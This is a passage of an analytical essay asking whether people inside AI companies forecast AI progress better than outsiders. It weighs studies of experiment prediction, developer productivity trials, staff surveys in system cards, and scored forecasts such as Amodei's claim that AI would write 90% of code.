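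The average correlation was 0.51 without any records and 0.77 when the model could read the records of other experiments in the same setting. Records from different settings helped less, raising the correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate test on pretraining. Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models in one setting, and the weakest model with records ranked the changes better than the strongest without them. Making one model reason for longer raised its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, but giving it the records with little reasoning raised it to 0.89.

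Records of past changes can mislead a forecaster who ignores the context. One proposed change was a variant of an optimizer called Muon. A simple statistical method looked up the most similar past changes, most of which had helped, and predicted that the loss would improve by 0.018. It got worse by 0.036 because the recipe already used Muon. The language model had no records for this case, but it predicted that the loss would worsen by 0.035. An experienced engineer would probably also have noticed that the recipe already used Muon.

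These results support developers' claims to intuition by showing that the success of experiments is partly predictable. But if a model can learn much of this from papers and logs, the knowledge isn't exclusive to the people who ran the experiments. An insider's advantage in predicting the next experiment may come largely from the company's private logs, and an outsider who had those logs could match much of it. However, the pretraining experiments used small models, with 100 to 190 million parameters, and nobody has published the same test on frontier runs.

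A model without records predicts less accurately, but its predictions are still useful. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five frontier models could predict the effects of 269 changes to solutions for eight small data-science contests. The best of them, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes, and its predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the actual results. It also made large mistakes. One change, intended to worsen the score, made the regularization of a dog-breed classifier ten times stronger. Opus 5.5 predicted a large drop, but the score improved substantially.

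Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes, because predicted changes grew more slowly than actual ones, with a slope of 0.61 for Opus 5.5. But part of any large change is luck that nobody could predict, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster with Opus 5.5's R² of 0.49 would have a slope of 0.49. Reversing the fit (0.49 / 0.61) shows that actual changes were on average about 0.8 times as large as Opus 5.5 predicted, so its predictions were, if anything, too bold. The researchers ran each change only once and didn't ask any people to make the same predictions, so the study can't show whether a human expert would do better.

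### Letting experts run experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Nvidia, on eight research problems of the kind that AI companies face, including selecting pretraining data and making models resist adversarial prompts. Each expert designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a coding model wrote and ran the code. Everyone had 40 hours of computing on a single H100 chip. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

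Jaffe and Sherburn then gave 20 language models the same problems and measured skill by the compute it saves. If an expert needs 20 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 10, the model has a multiplier of 2. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, had a multiplier of 0.07, so the best human attempts could match its final score with an estimated 7% of its compute. Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost about $280 each, compared with about $9,100 for a person's.

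The experts were far ahead of the language models of two years earlier, but later lost their lead. No beginners took part, so the study doesn't show how much of the experts' skill came from experience. Part of that skill was judging which improvements were real. The strongest experts measured how much the score varied between identical runs in their first experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run to check. Measuring this variation is valuable, but anyone can read about the habit and adopt it, so it is relational tacit knowledge in Collins's scheme.

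Wen's judges did no better than chance, while these experts did well when they could test their ideas. The tasks differ too much to compare strictly, but the contrast suggests that much of the craft lies in choosing an experiment, reading its result and choosing the next one. Language models also benefit from running experiments. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) added a model to an automated research agent to choose which candidate solutions to run. When the model based its choices on plans, code and earlier results, the agent's average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711. The score reached 0.729 when the model could also run small pilot experiments.

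Jaffe and Sherburn also tested prediction alone, on 1,173 experiments from the main study. The best models closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess (that the score won't change) and the error that random variation makes unavoidable. They didn't ask their 24 experts the same questions, which would have been a good test of human intuition. TasteVal also doesn't test the choice of which problems are worth solving, and its problems come with a clean score. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four problems, the multipliers of the two models they tried fell by roughly half.

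### What developers believe about their own speed

Amodei told Patel that coding models had sped up work by 15% to 20%. Developers often make such estimates, and METR ran a trial to test how accurate they are. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 programmers to do 246 real tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. Before each task, the programmers estimated how long it would take with and without AI tools. The researchers then decided at random, with equal odds, whether to allow AI on that task.

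The programmers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. After the study, they estimated that it had cut the time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

The same programmers' time estimates correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they could tell fairly well which tasks would take longer. They also had some idea of where AI would help, since it didn't slow them down on the tasks where they had predicted the largest savings, but they were wrong about its average effect. This fits the conditions for reliable intuition, because programmers find out how long every task took but almost never do the same task both with and without AI. Some of them said that working with AI took less effort, which they may have mistaken for speed.

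Becker and colleagues also asked outsiders to forecast the result, which makes the trial one of the few direct comparisons between AI specialists and other experts. The 54 machine-learning specialists, some of them from frontier laboratories, predicted on average that AI would cut the time by 38%, and the 34 economists predicted 39%. Knowing how to build AI systems gave the specialists no visible advantage over the economists, and both groups were further off than the programmers themselves. The published averages don't separate laboratory staff from academics, so one of those groups may have done better.

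The trial tested early-2025 tools on large codebases that the programmers already knew well, and Becker and colleagues warn against generalizing from it. METR (2026) reported on a larger trial that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI seemed to cut task time by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the original study (interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase). For the new developers, the estimated cut was 4% (interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase).

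METR doesn't trust these figures, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, and one finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The missing tasks are probably those where AI helps most, so METR thinks its estimate of the speedup is likely to be a lower bound. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyses the data and estimates a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Again, the developers seem to have been better at predicting which tasks AI would speed up than by how much.

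The 24% saving that the programmers expected in early 2025 lies well within the later interval for the returning developers. They may have been right about the direction but about half a year too early. Their estimate of how much AI was already helping in spring 2025 was wrong, but it was close to a decent forecast.

### Staff surveys as official evidence

Anthropic has used this kind of judgement to assess how dangerous its models are. Its safety policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. No benchmark measures that ability directly, so the company asked its staff and published their answers in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models.

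According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), none of 18 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool thought the model could do the job. The card for Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports that none of 16 staff thought the model could become a drop-in replacement within three months, even with better tools. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), one of 18 respondents thought the company already had such a replacement, and four gave the model a 50% chance of qualifying after three months of work on the tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would have fallen if it had discussed the question with the respondents, as they did after such discussions about Opus 4.6.

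The surveys are too small to show a trend. If none of 18 people say yes, up to about 15% of a larger group might still say yes, and one yes in 18 is well within that range. The respondents weren't a random sample, and their employer had an interest in the answer. More basically, people interpret "replace an entry-level researcher" differently, as the conversations about Opus 4.6 showed.

Anthropic also asked staff how much more productive the models made them. The median answer was 100% for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and answers for Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%. For Mythos Preview the average was around a fourfold increase. METR's programmers overestimated their own speed by about 40 percentage points, so these numbers deserve little weight as measurements, though the staff may well be right that the help is large and growing. The card for Mythos Preview argues that a fourfold gain in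 people's output would speed up research progress much less, since experiments also need compute.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic analysed a trend as well as the survey. It combined benchmark scores into one index, much as Epoch does, and checked whether the index had begun to rise faster, which could be a sign that AI was speeding up AI research. The index was rising faster, but Anthropic attributed this to its human researchers and not to help from AI. The slope is explicit extrapolation, partly from private results, and the explanation for it is a judgement by insiders. The interpretation of the steeper slope therefore depended on a judgement that outsiders can't check without the company's records of who made which advance.

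### Judgement about the trend

Of these tests, Anthropic's survey, with its three-month horizon, comes closest to addressing a claim about AI's trajectory. Wen's judges and TasteVal's experts assessed the next experiment, and METR's programmers assessed their own productivity at the time. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether people who train frontier models forecast AI's abilities a year or more ahead better than a statistician who has only the public data.

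These judgements still affect the forecast dates. The AI Futures Model, a well-known model for forecasting AI progress, requires a figure for how fast AI systems' research skill improves as their general capability grows. Until recently, forecasters estimated this by judgement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who helped build the model, used parameters under which research skill doubles about every 8 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index. Jaffe and Sherburn replaced this with their own measurement, a doubling every 4.6 points since December 2025. The median date for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

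The measurement hardly refutes the judgement, though, since its 95% interval of 3.1 to 8.8 points includes Kokotajlo's figure. Jaffe and Sherburn call the exercise a naive extrapolation, which assumes that skill on eight small problems grows at the same rate as skill in a frontier laboratory, and that the choice of problems improves just as fast. The answer also depends on how they score the same runs. The compute multiplier has doubled every 3 months since December 2025, but the quality of the final result has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear sign of acceleration. Choosing between these measures also takes judgement, and a developer's experience might help. She could say, for example, whether her company is short of compute for experiments, in which case the multiplier matters more.

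In a simple direct test, researchers would give the same public data on a fixed day to people who have trained frontier models and people who haven't. Both groups would forecast scores on several measures one, two and three years ahead, as would someone who only fitted a line to the data. To separate craft intuition from knowledge of private results, the researchers would also need to include engineers who had left their companies about a year earlier. Their feel for training would be nearly intact, but their inside information would be out of date. Carlini was almost in that position when he wrote his forecast. Forecasting tournaments already collect dated predictions from many people, but they would need to recruit and label enough of these engineers to detect differences between the groups' forecasts.

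## Private information and the record of past forecasts

An engineer who leaves an AI company loses more foresight if her job there let her see further ahead. Past forecasts can then help show whether insiders have any advantage beyond this.

### What a job inside is worth

The figure of about 2.5 months comes from a thought experiment by Buck and Anders. Buck imagined learning more about AI either from a crystal ball that showed him everything he would know n months from now, or from a job at a company such as OpenAI, with the access that staff normally get. His median guess was that he would have no preference between the two when n was 2.5. The company staff he asked tended to agree, though he would like someone to run a proper survey.

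Buck's figure of 2.5 months is his estimate of how far the information would help him make AI go well, which involves more than forecasting. He thinks the most valuable inside knowledge is about how companies train a model's character and deal with misbehaviour. Knowing what unreleased models can do is less useful to him, and knowing about new algorithms has been the least useful. He already talks to company researchers all the time and sometimes hears what sound like leaks, so someone who only reads the newspapers would gain more than 2.5 months from the same job.

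Farmer and Lafond's error formula gives a rough estimate of how much such a lead helps a forecaster. The estimate assumes that AI progress behaves like the technology costs they studied and that the public record covers three years, about the same period as Clark's list of time horizons. An insider who is 2.5 months ahead has a slightly longer record and a slightly shorter period to forecast. The table shows how much this reduces the typical error, both for that lead and for the ten-month lead that OpenAI's staff had with o1.

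| Length of forecast | Error reduction from a 2.5-month lead | Error reduction from a 10-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 26% | The insider already knows the result |
| 1 year | 14% | 64% |
| 3 years | 7% | 25% |

The engineer is forecasting a little over two years ahead, to the end of 2028, so a 2.5-month lead would reduce her typical error by about 8%. This calculation treats private results as a few more points on the same curve, so it would understate the value of seeing a new method that changes the slope, like the one behind o1.

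### Surprises and silences

Some private results help forecasters more than the length of the insiders' head start suggests. Buck thinks the Chinchilla scaling laws would have helped outsiders predict AI progress. He also believes OpenAI's staff learned well before outsiders that scaling up RL on multi-step agent tasks would not be enough for massive gains. Negative results like this are especially useful to forecasters because companies seldom announce what failed.

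People inside AI companies have also been surprised. ChatGPT's success with the public seems to have surprised everyone, including the people at OpenAI who had worked on it and could already use it. DeepSeek v3, an open-weight Chinese model (one that anyone can download), was much better than most people expected, including employees of American AI companies, whose access to their own models gave them no information about what DeepSeek was building.

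Narayanan and colleagues based their case against deferring to insiders on another surprise. In late 2024, three news reports revealed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next models. Industry leaders had been assuring people that scaling would continue for a few more years, but many quickly changed their story. The critics concluded that insiders were guessing like everyone else. They thought a few months' advantage mattered little in a three-year forecast, and the 7% in the table supports them.

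Another, less flattering explanation of the episode is that insiders' useful private information did not reach the public. Staff at the three companies presumably knew about the disappointing runs before reporters did, but their leaders' public statements stayed optimistic. Insiders' knowledge helps outsiders only to the extent that insiders share it.

Outsiders also couldn't tell why the bigger models hadn't appeared. The critics listed several possible reasons, including failed training runs and models that didn't improve on GPT-4 enough to be worth releasing. An insider could have used private results and some craft to judge which reason was right. Even so, the critics called it premature to declare the end of model scaling, and Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that pretraining was still producing gains. On this question, three outsiders did better than the insiders who had changed their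 minds.

### Models held back in 2026

Buck and Anders expected insiders' lead to shrink as competition pushed companies to release models quickly, and to grow again if one company got far enough ahead to keep its best models for its own research. In 2026 companies held models back for safety reasons instead, but published a lot about them. Anthropic had no plans to release Claude Mythos Preview when Buck and Anders wrote, yet it published evaluation results a month after staff began using the model. In early August, nearly four weeks before it began releasing its Astra model, OpenAI disclosed that the model might have critical cyber capabilities.

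Outsiders who extended benchmark trends therefore lost little by not having private information. They did lack experience working with the models, which probably makes insiders so confident.

Buck and the critics both point to open-weight models as a sign that companies have few lasting secrets. Buck thinks these models are not far behind closed ones, even though their developers have less compute and worse data. He adds that the developers probably trained them partly on the output of closed models, so the developers may be further behind in know-how than their models are in ability. In September 2026 the best closed model scored 58 on Artificial Analysis's index of benchmarks, and the best open-weight model scored about 46, according to its maker, Xiaomi. The 12-point gap can't be converted into months without a trend for the index, but it is big enough to cast doubt on the idea that all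 developers are level.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published in April 2025, Cotra and Narayanan imagined being able to see AI companies' internal experiments and usage logs. Narayanan said he would change his views substantially if these showed AI systems rapidly reaching the level of team leads, making procurement decisions and moving significant sums of money.

Companies have since published some of this information. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of human labour. But high-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people still set the research priorities. Narayanan's condition has not been met, but outsiders can now watch for it.

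### Ninety percent of the code

On 10 March 2025 Amodei made one of the few famous insider claims that give a time frame. According to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he thought that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and that in twelve months we "may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...". He said programmers would still have to decide what the software was for and how it should be designed.

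Whether Amodei's forecast was right depends on which code he meant. The six months he gave ended in September 2025. A month later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated Claude's share of Anthropic's code, partly from conversations with its employees. Fortune (2026) gathered figures for other companies in January. In June 2026, Anthropic published its own measurement in *When AI builds itself*.

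| Meaning of "the code" | Share written by AI | Result at six months |
|---|---|---|
| Code across the software industry | About 30% at Microsoft (April 2025); about 29% of US Python functions on GitHub (study published in January 2026) | Far off |
| Code merged into Anthropic's codebase | About 50% (October 2025); over 80% (May 2026) | Wrong, but much closer a year after the forecast |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | Probably closer to 90% than 50% (October 2025) | Perhaps right, but hard to measure |
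| Merged code on a minority of Anthropic's teams | Around 90% (October 2025) | Right |

Amodei preferred interpretations that favored the prediction. In autumn 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it held on many teams but not uniformly. He told Patel in February 2026 that it had come true at least in some places. Anthropic explained in June that its leaders' estimates of 90% or more included scripts and experimental code. Anthropic's own figure of over 80% covers only lines merged to production and is probably a little low, because some of the remaining lines were generated automatically rather than typed by people.

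The Redwood writer tried to quantify the miss. A forecast of three to six months suggests a median of about four and a half months and perhaps a 65% chance of success within six, which leaves a 35% chance of a miss. An outsider who had put the chance of a miss at 70% would have given the actual outcome twice the probability, which forecasters count as one bit of credit. The writer had expected Amodei to be wrong and claimed a little over one bit. The writer also guessed that reaching 90% would take 9 to 15 months, and Anthropic's figure for month 14 fits the later part of that range.

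Amodei's forecast missed despite his access to private results. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of merged code before Claude Code, its programming tool, launched in February 2025. Amodei was therefore forecasting a jump from a few percent to 90% within six months, and he could have looked up the starting figure. He was right that the share would rise enormously, which many people doubted, but his timing was off by a factor of two or three.

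### The research intern

OpenAI reports more success with its target of building an automated research intern. In October 2025 Sam Altman said "we think it is plausible" that the company would have one by September 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal by its own measurements. It defined an intern as a system that people direct and that can finish clearly specified research jobs, including some that would take an experienced person several days.

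OpenAI chose the target and the definition, took the measurements and judged the result. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Human interns need help too, so these interventions don't refute the claim, but an outsider couldn't have said in advance how many would count as failure.

Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, offered a more practical test when he told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. If OpenAI hires fewer interns as a result, that will be better evidence than its definition, though other things also affect hiring.

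Altman's statement was also closer to a plan than a forecast. A company can move staff and compute towards a goal it has announced, whereas Farmer and Lafond could not affect the price of solar panels. Meeting the deadline is a sign that OpenAI knows its own projects, which is useful for judging its other plans. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI can predict how the field will develop.

### A doubling time from 2018

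Explicit extrapolation by insiders has failed as well. *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, and Danny Hernandez, estimated the compute used to train 15 well-known AI systems and found that the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* used about ten times as much data and found a doubling time closer to 6 months. It concluded that analyses based on the 2018 figure had projected growth about twice as fast as they should have. Someone who thought human-level AI needed a million times more compute (20 doublings) would have expected it in less than six years at the faster rate and in ten at the slower one.

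Amodei and Hernandez's estimate of a doubling every 3.4 months described the past reasonably well. A refit of the same years with 31 systems gives 3.7 months. But the end of their trend line depended heavily on DeepMind's Go-playing programs, which used far more compute than anyone had used before. The largest of these, AlphaGo Zero, appeared in October 2017 and remained the largest known training run for almost four years. A doubling every 3.4 months would have produced runs about 12,000 times larger over that period.

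Their craft knowledge from training models made the points on the chart more accurate. When a paper gave only the number of chips and the training time, they assumed from experience that the chips had been busy 33% of the time. For AlexNet, the image-recognition network that began the modern period, this method came within about 10% of a direct count. But they couldn't use that experience to predict how long DeepMind and others would keep increasing their spending. They wrote that past trends "are not sufficient to predict how long the trend will continue", though they still thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term.

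Outsiders could see the difficulty within weeks. In July 2018, Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* examined what would follow if the growth continued. A later essay, *On AI and Compute*, cites his point that the compute a dollar could buy was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly than the compute used in the largest projects, so companies were driving the trend by spending more.

OpenAI had estimated that the hardware for the largest training runs of 2018 cost single-digit millions of dollars. If the figure was $5 million, four more years of the trend would have required about $6 billion to $30 billion of chips for one run. Even a reader with no feel for training models could have doubted that anyone would spend that much in 2022.

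### An outsiders' curve

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, a February 2025 paper by researchers outside the big laboratories, made a similar forecast of scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs that a model has to fix. Companies had stopped publishing the compute behind their best models, so the researchers used release dates instead. They fitted a straight line relating release date to a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, and then an S-shaped curve relating that rating to the benchmark score.

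The method was first tested by hiding recent models and predicting their scores from older ones. Its typical error was 9.5 percentage points. When scores were predicted through ratings, a model's release date was a better predictor than its training compute, which gave an error of 19.7 points. This is probably because dates also reflect better methods.

For January 2026 they predicted scores of 87% for the best systems with elaborate supporting software and 54% for models with a simple set of tools. The best widely reported score by then was 80.9%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which scored about 74% with a very simple set of tools. The first forecast was about 6 points too high, well within the method's usual error, and the second was about 20 points too low.

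The researchers had written down the assumptions that explain both misses. They warned that their forecast might be too low because it did not allow for models that spend more compute on reasoning. Such models then became dominant, which made the simple set of tools much more effective. The researchers also assumed that a perfect system would score 100%. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is at least 82 of the 500 problems, so an honest solver might have struggled to get much above 84%. Amodei's forecast about code came with no stated assumptions that anyone could correct in this way.

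### Tournaments and panels

Forecasting tournaments collect many dated predictions at once, which makes it harder to remember only the good ones. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which compared specialists in AI and other dangers with superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it about 9%. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. Across four questions about AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10%, compared with about 25% for the specialists. Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the specialists were closer. Across all the tournament's short-term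 questions, including those on other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The institute's newer panel still expects slow progress. In spring 2026 it asked experts and superforecasters when artificial general intelligence would exist, defined as AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Among dates before 2100, the median was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. The institute noted that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a good reason to discount the panel's benchmark forecasts but a weaker reason to discount its dates, since benchmark scores have often risen faster than AI's effects on ordinary work.

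AI Futures, the group behind the AI Futures Model, made the opposite mistake. In April 2025 it published a detailed scenario, *AI 2027*, and early in 2026 it graded the parts about 2025. It found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, though most of its qualitative predictions were on track. At that pace, a development predicted to take 12 months would take about 18. Like OpenAI, the group graded its own forecasts, but it had published many of the numbers beforehand, so others can check the grades.

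### Errors of trend and errors of judgement

A trend error comes from a fitted line, either because the forecaster gets the slope wrong or because the trend changes. Amodei and Hernandez made such an error in 2018, and the SWE-bench forecasters made a smaller one by setting the ceiling too high. A judgement error comes from something the forecaster added to the data or used instead of data. Amodei's date for reaching 90% was a judgement error, because he cited no data series, and so were the low odds that superforecasters gave to an Olympiad gold medal.

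Forecasts based on judgement erred in both directions. The laboratory head predicted progress that was too fast, and the tournament forecasters predicted progress that was too slow. Forecasts based on trends didn't always have smaller errors. Extending the 2018 line to 2021 would have produced an error of a factor of thousands, far larger than Amodei's error about code. But a fitted trend lets people find the faulty assumption afterwards, and sometimes beforehand, as Carey did.

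Insiders' greatest forecasting success also rested on a trend. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that around 2019 his group at OpenAI measured how models improved when they cost $1,000 to $10,000 to train, and forecast that the improvement would continue at $100 million and beyond. Many people inside and outside OpenAI doubted the forecast, but it held up. Amodei pointed out that the early training runs cost about as much as an academic grant, so a university group could have measured the same curves. His group contributed the willingness to believe that the trend would continue, and experience of training models may well have helped with that. Their view was unusual enough in 2019 to count strongly in their favour, though one big success isn't enough to tell good judgement from luck.

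No forecasting record isolates the effect of hands-on experience. Few of the specialists in the 2022 tournament had trained frontier models. The institute's panel combines people from industry, universities and policy. AI Futures includes Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI, alongside people known for forecasting. METR reported machine-learning specialists as one group in its trial of programmers' speed. Two cases come closest to a matched comparison, because in each an insider and an outsider considered the same question. Carey's doubts about compute growth held up better than the insiders' reasons for expecting it to continue, and the Redwood writer's forecast about code was better than Amodei's. Two cases are far too few to show that outsiders forecast better, and people remember them partly because a well-known insider was wrong.

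### Who gets heard, and who stays

The scored claims come from an unusual set of speakers. Journalists writing about AI and programming mostly ask chief executives. Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025), for example, opens with Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Forecasts like the Redwood writer's, which puts the median date for fully automating research engineering at the leading company around the start of 2032, rarely make headlines.

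Belief in fast progress also affects who works at a laboratory. Amodei says that Anthropic's founders were among the first people at OpenAI to be convinced by scaling, and that they left together. People who find the case for fast progress weak have less reason to join such a company or stay there. Some of the agreement among its staff about the future therefore predates anything they learned inside.

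Narayanan and colleagues argue that financial incentives matter more. They point out that Ilya Sutskever had a reason to praise scaling while OpenAI was raising funds, and a reason to say that the age of scaling was over after he founded a startup with much less capital. The facts fit this explanation, but they also fit the possibility that he changed his mind and left to try something else. Incentives are a good reason to ask for evidence, but they don't show that a forecast is false. Forecasts can also be wrong without them, as when Carlini, who had no company to promote, underestimated language models for years.

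Anthropic's position in 2026 shows how mixed a developer's incentives can be. Fortune (2026) noted that the company, valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published *When AI builds itself*. Rapid progress attracts investors, but the text also warns that people could lose control of AI systems. Fortune also reported that Anthropic was urging an industrywide pause, though Anthropic had written that the world should have the option to slow down or pause, and that Anthropic itself expected to do so if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

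Conditions and hedges often get lost in this way, and they make insiders' records hard to score. Amodei's sentence about "essentially all of the code" contains the word "may", so no outcome could prove it false. Zuckerberg said in April 2025 that for one project AI would "probably" do "maybe half" of the development within a year. People remember the hedge in such a claim only when the claim turns out to be wrong. A fair scorer would leave out hedged claims whether or not they came true, including some of the insiders' best-known successes.

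People also judge missed forecasts more leniently as time passes. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) began as a calendar reminder to revisit Amodei's forecast after a year, in the expectation of laughing at it. The post instead concluded that Amodei hadn't been exactly right but had mostly been too glib. Coding tools had improved so much by then that being early seemed a small fault, though it would have mattered a great deal to someone planning to hire or train programmers by September 2025.

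Narayanan and colleagues suggested collecting and scoring every prediction that prominent insiders have made about AI in the past ten years. This would largely remove the bias that comes from remembering mainly the successes, although someone would still have to decide what the vague predictions meant. The Redwood writer asked Anthropic for forecasts covering the next 3 to 12 months with clear criteria, and promised to praise chief executives who make such forecasts, so that criticism of failed ones doesn't lead everyone to stay vague.

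OpenAI's next dated goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it describes as a system that can advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision. It could publish the criteria for success now, including how many human interventions it will allow and on tasks of what length, and let someone else judge whether the system meets them.
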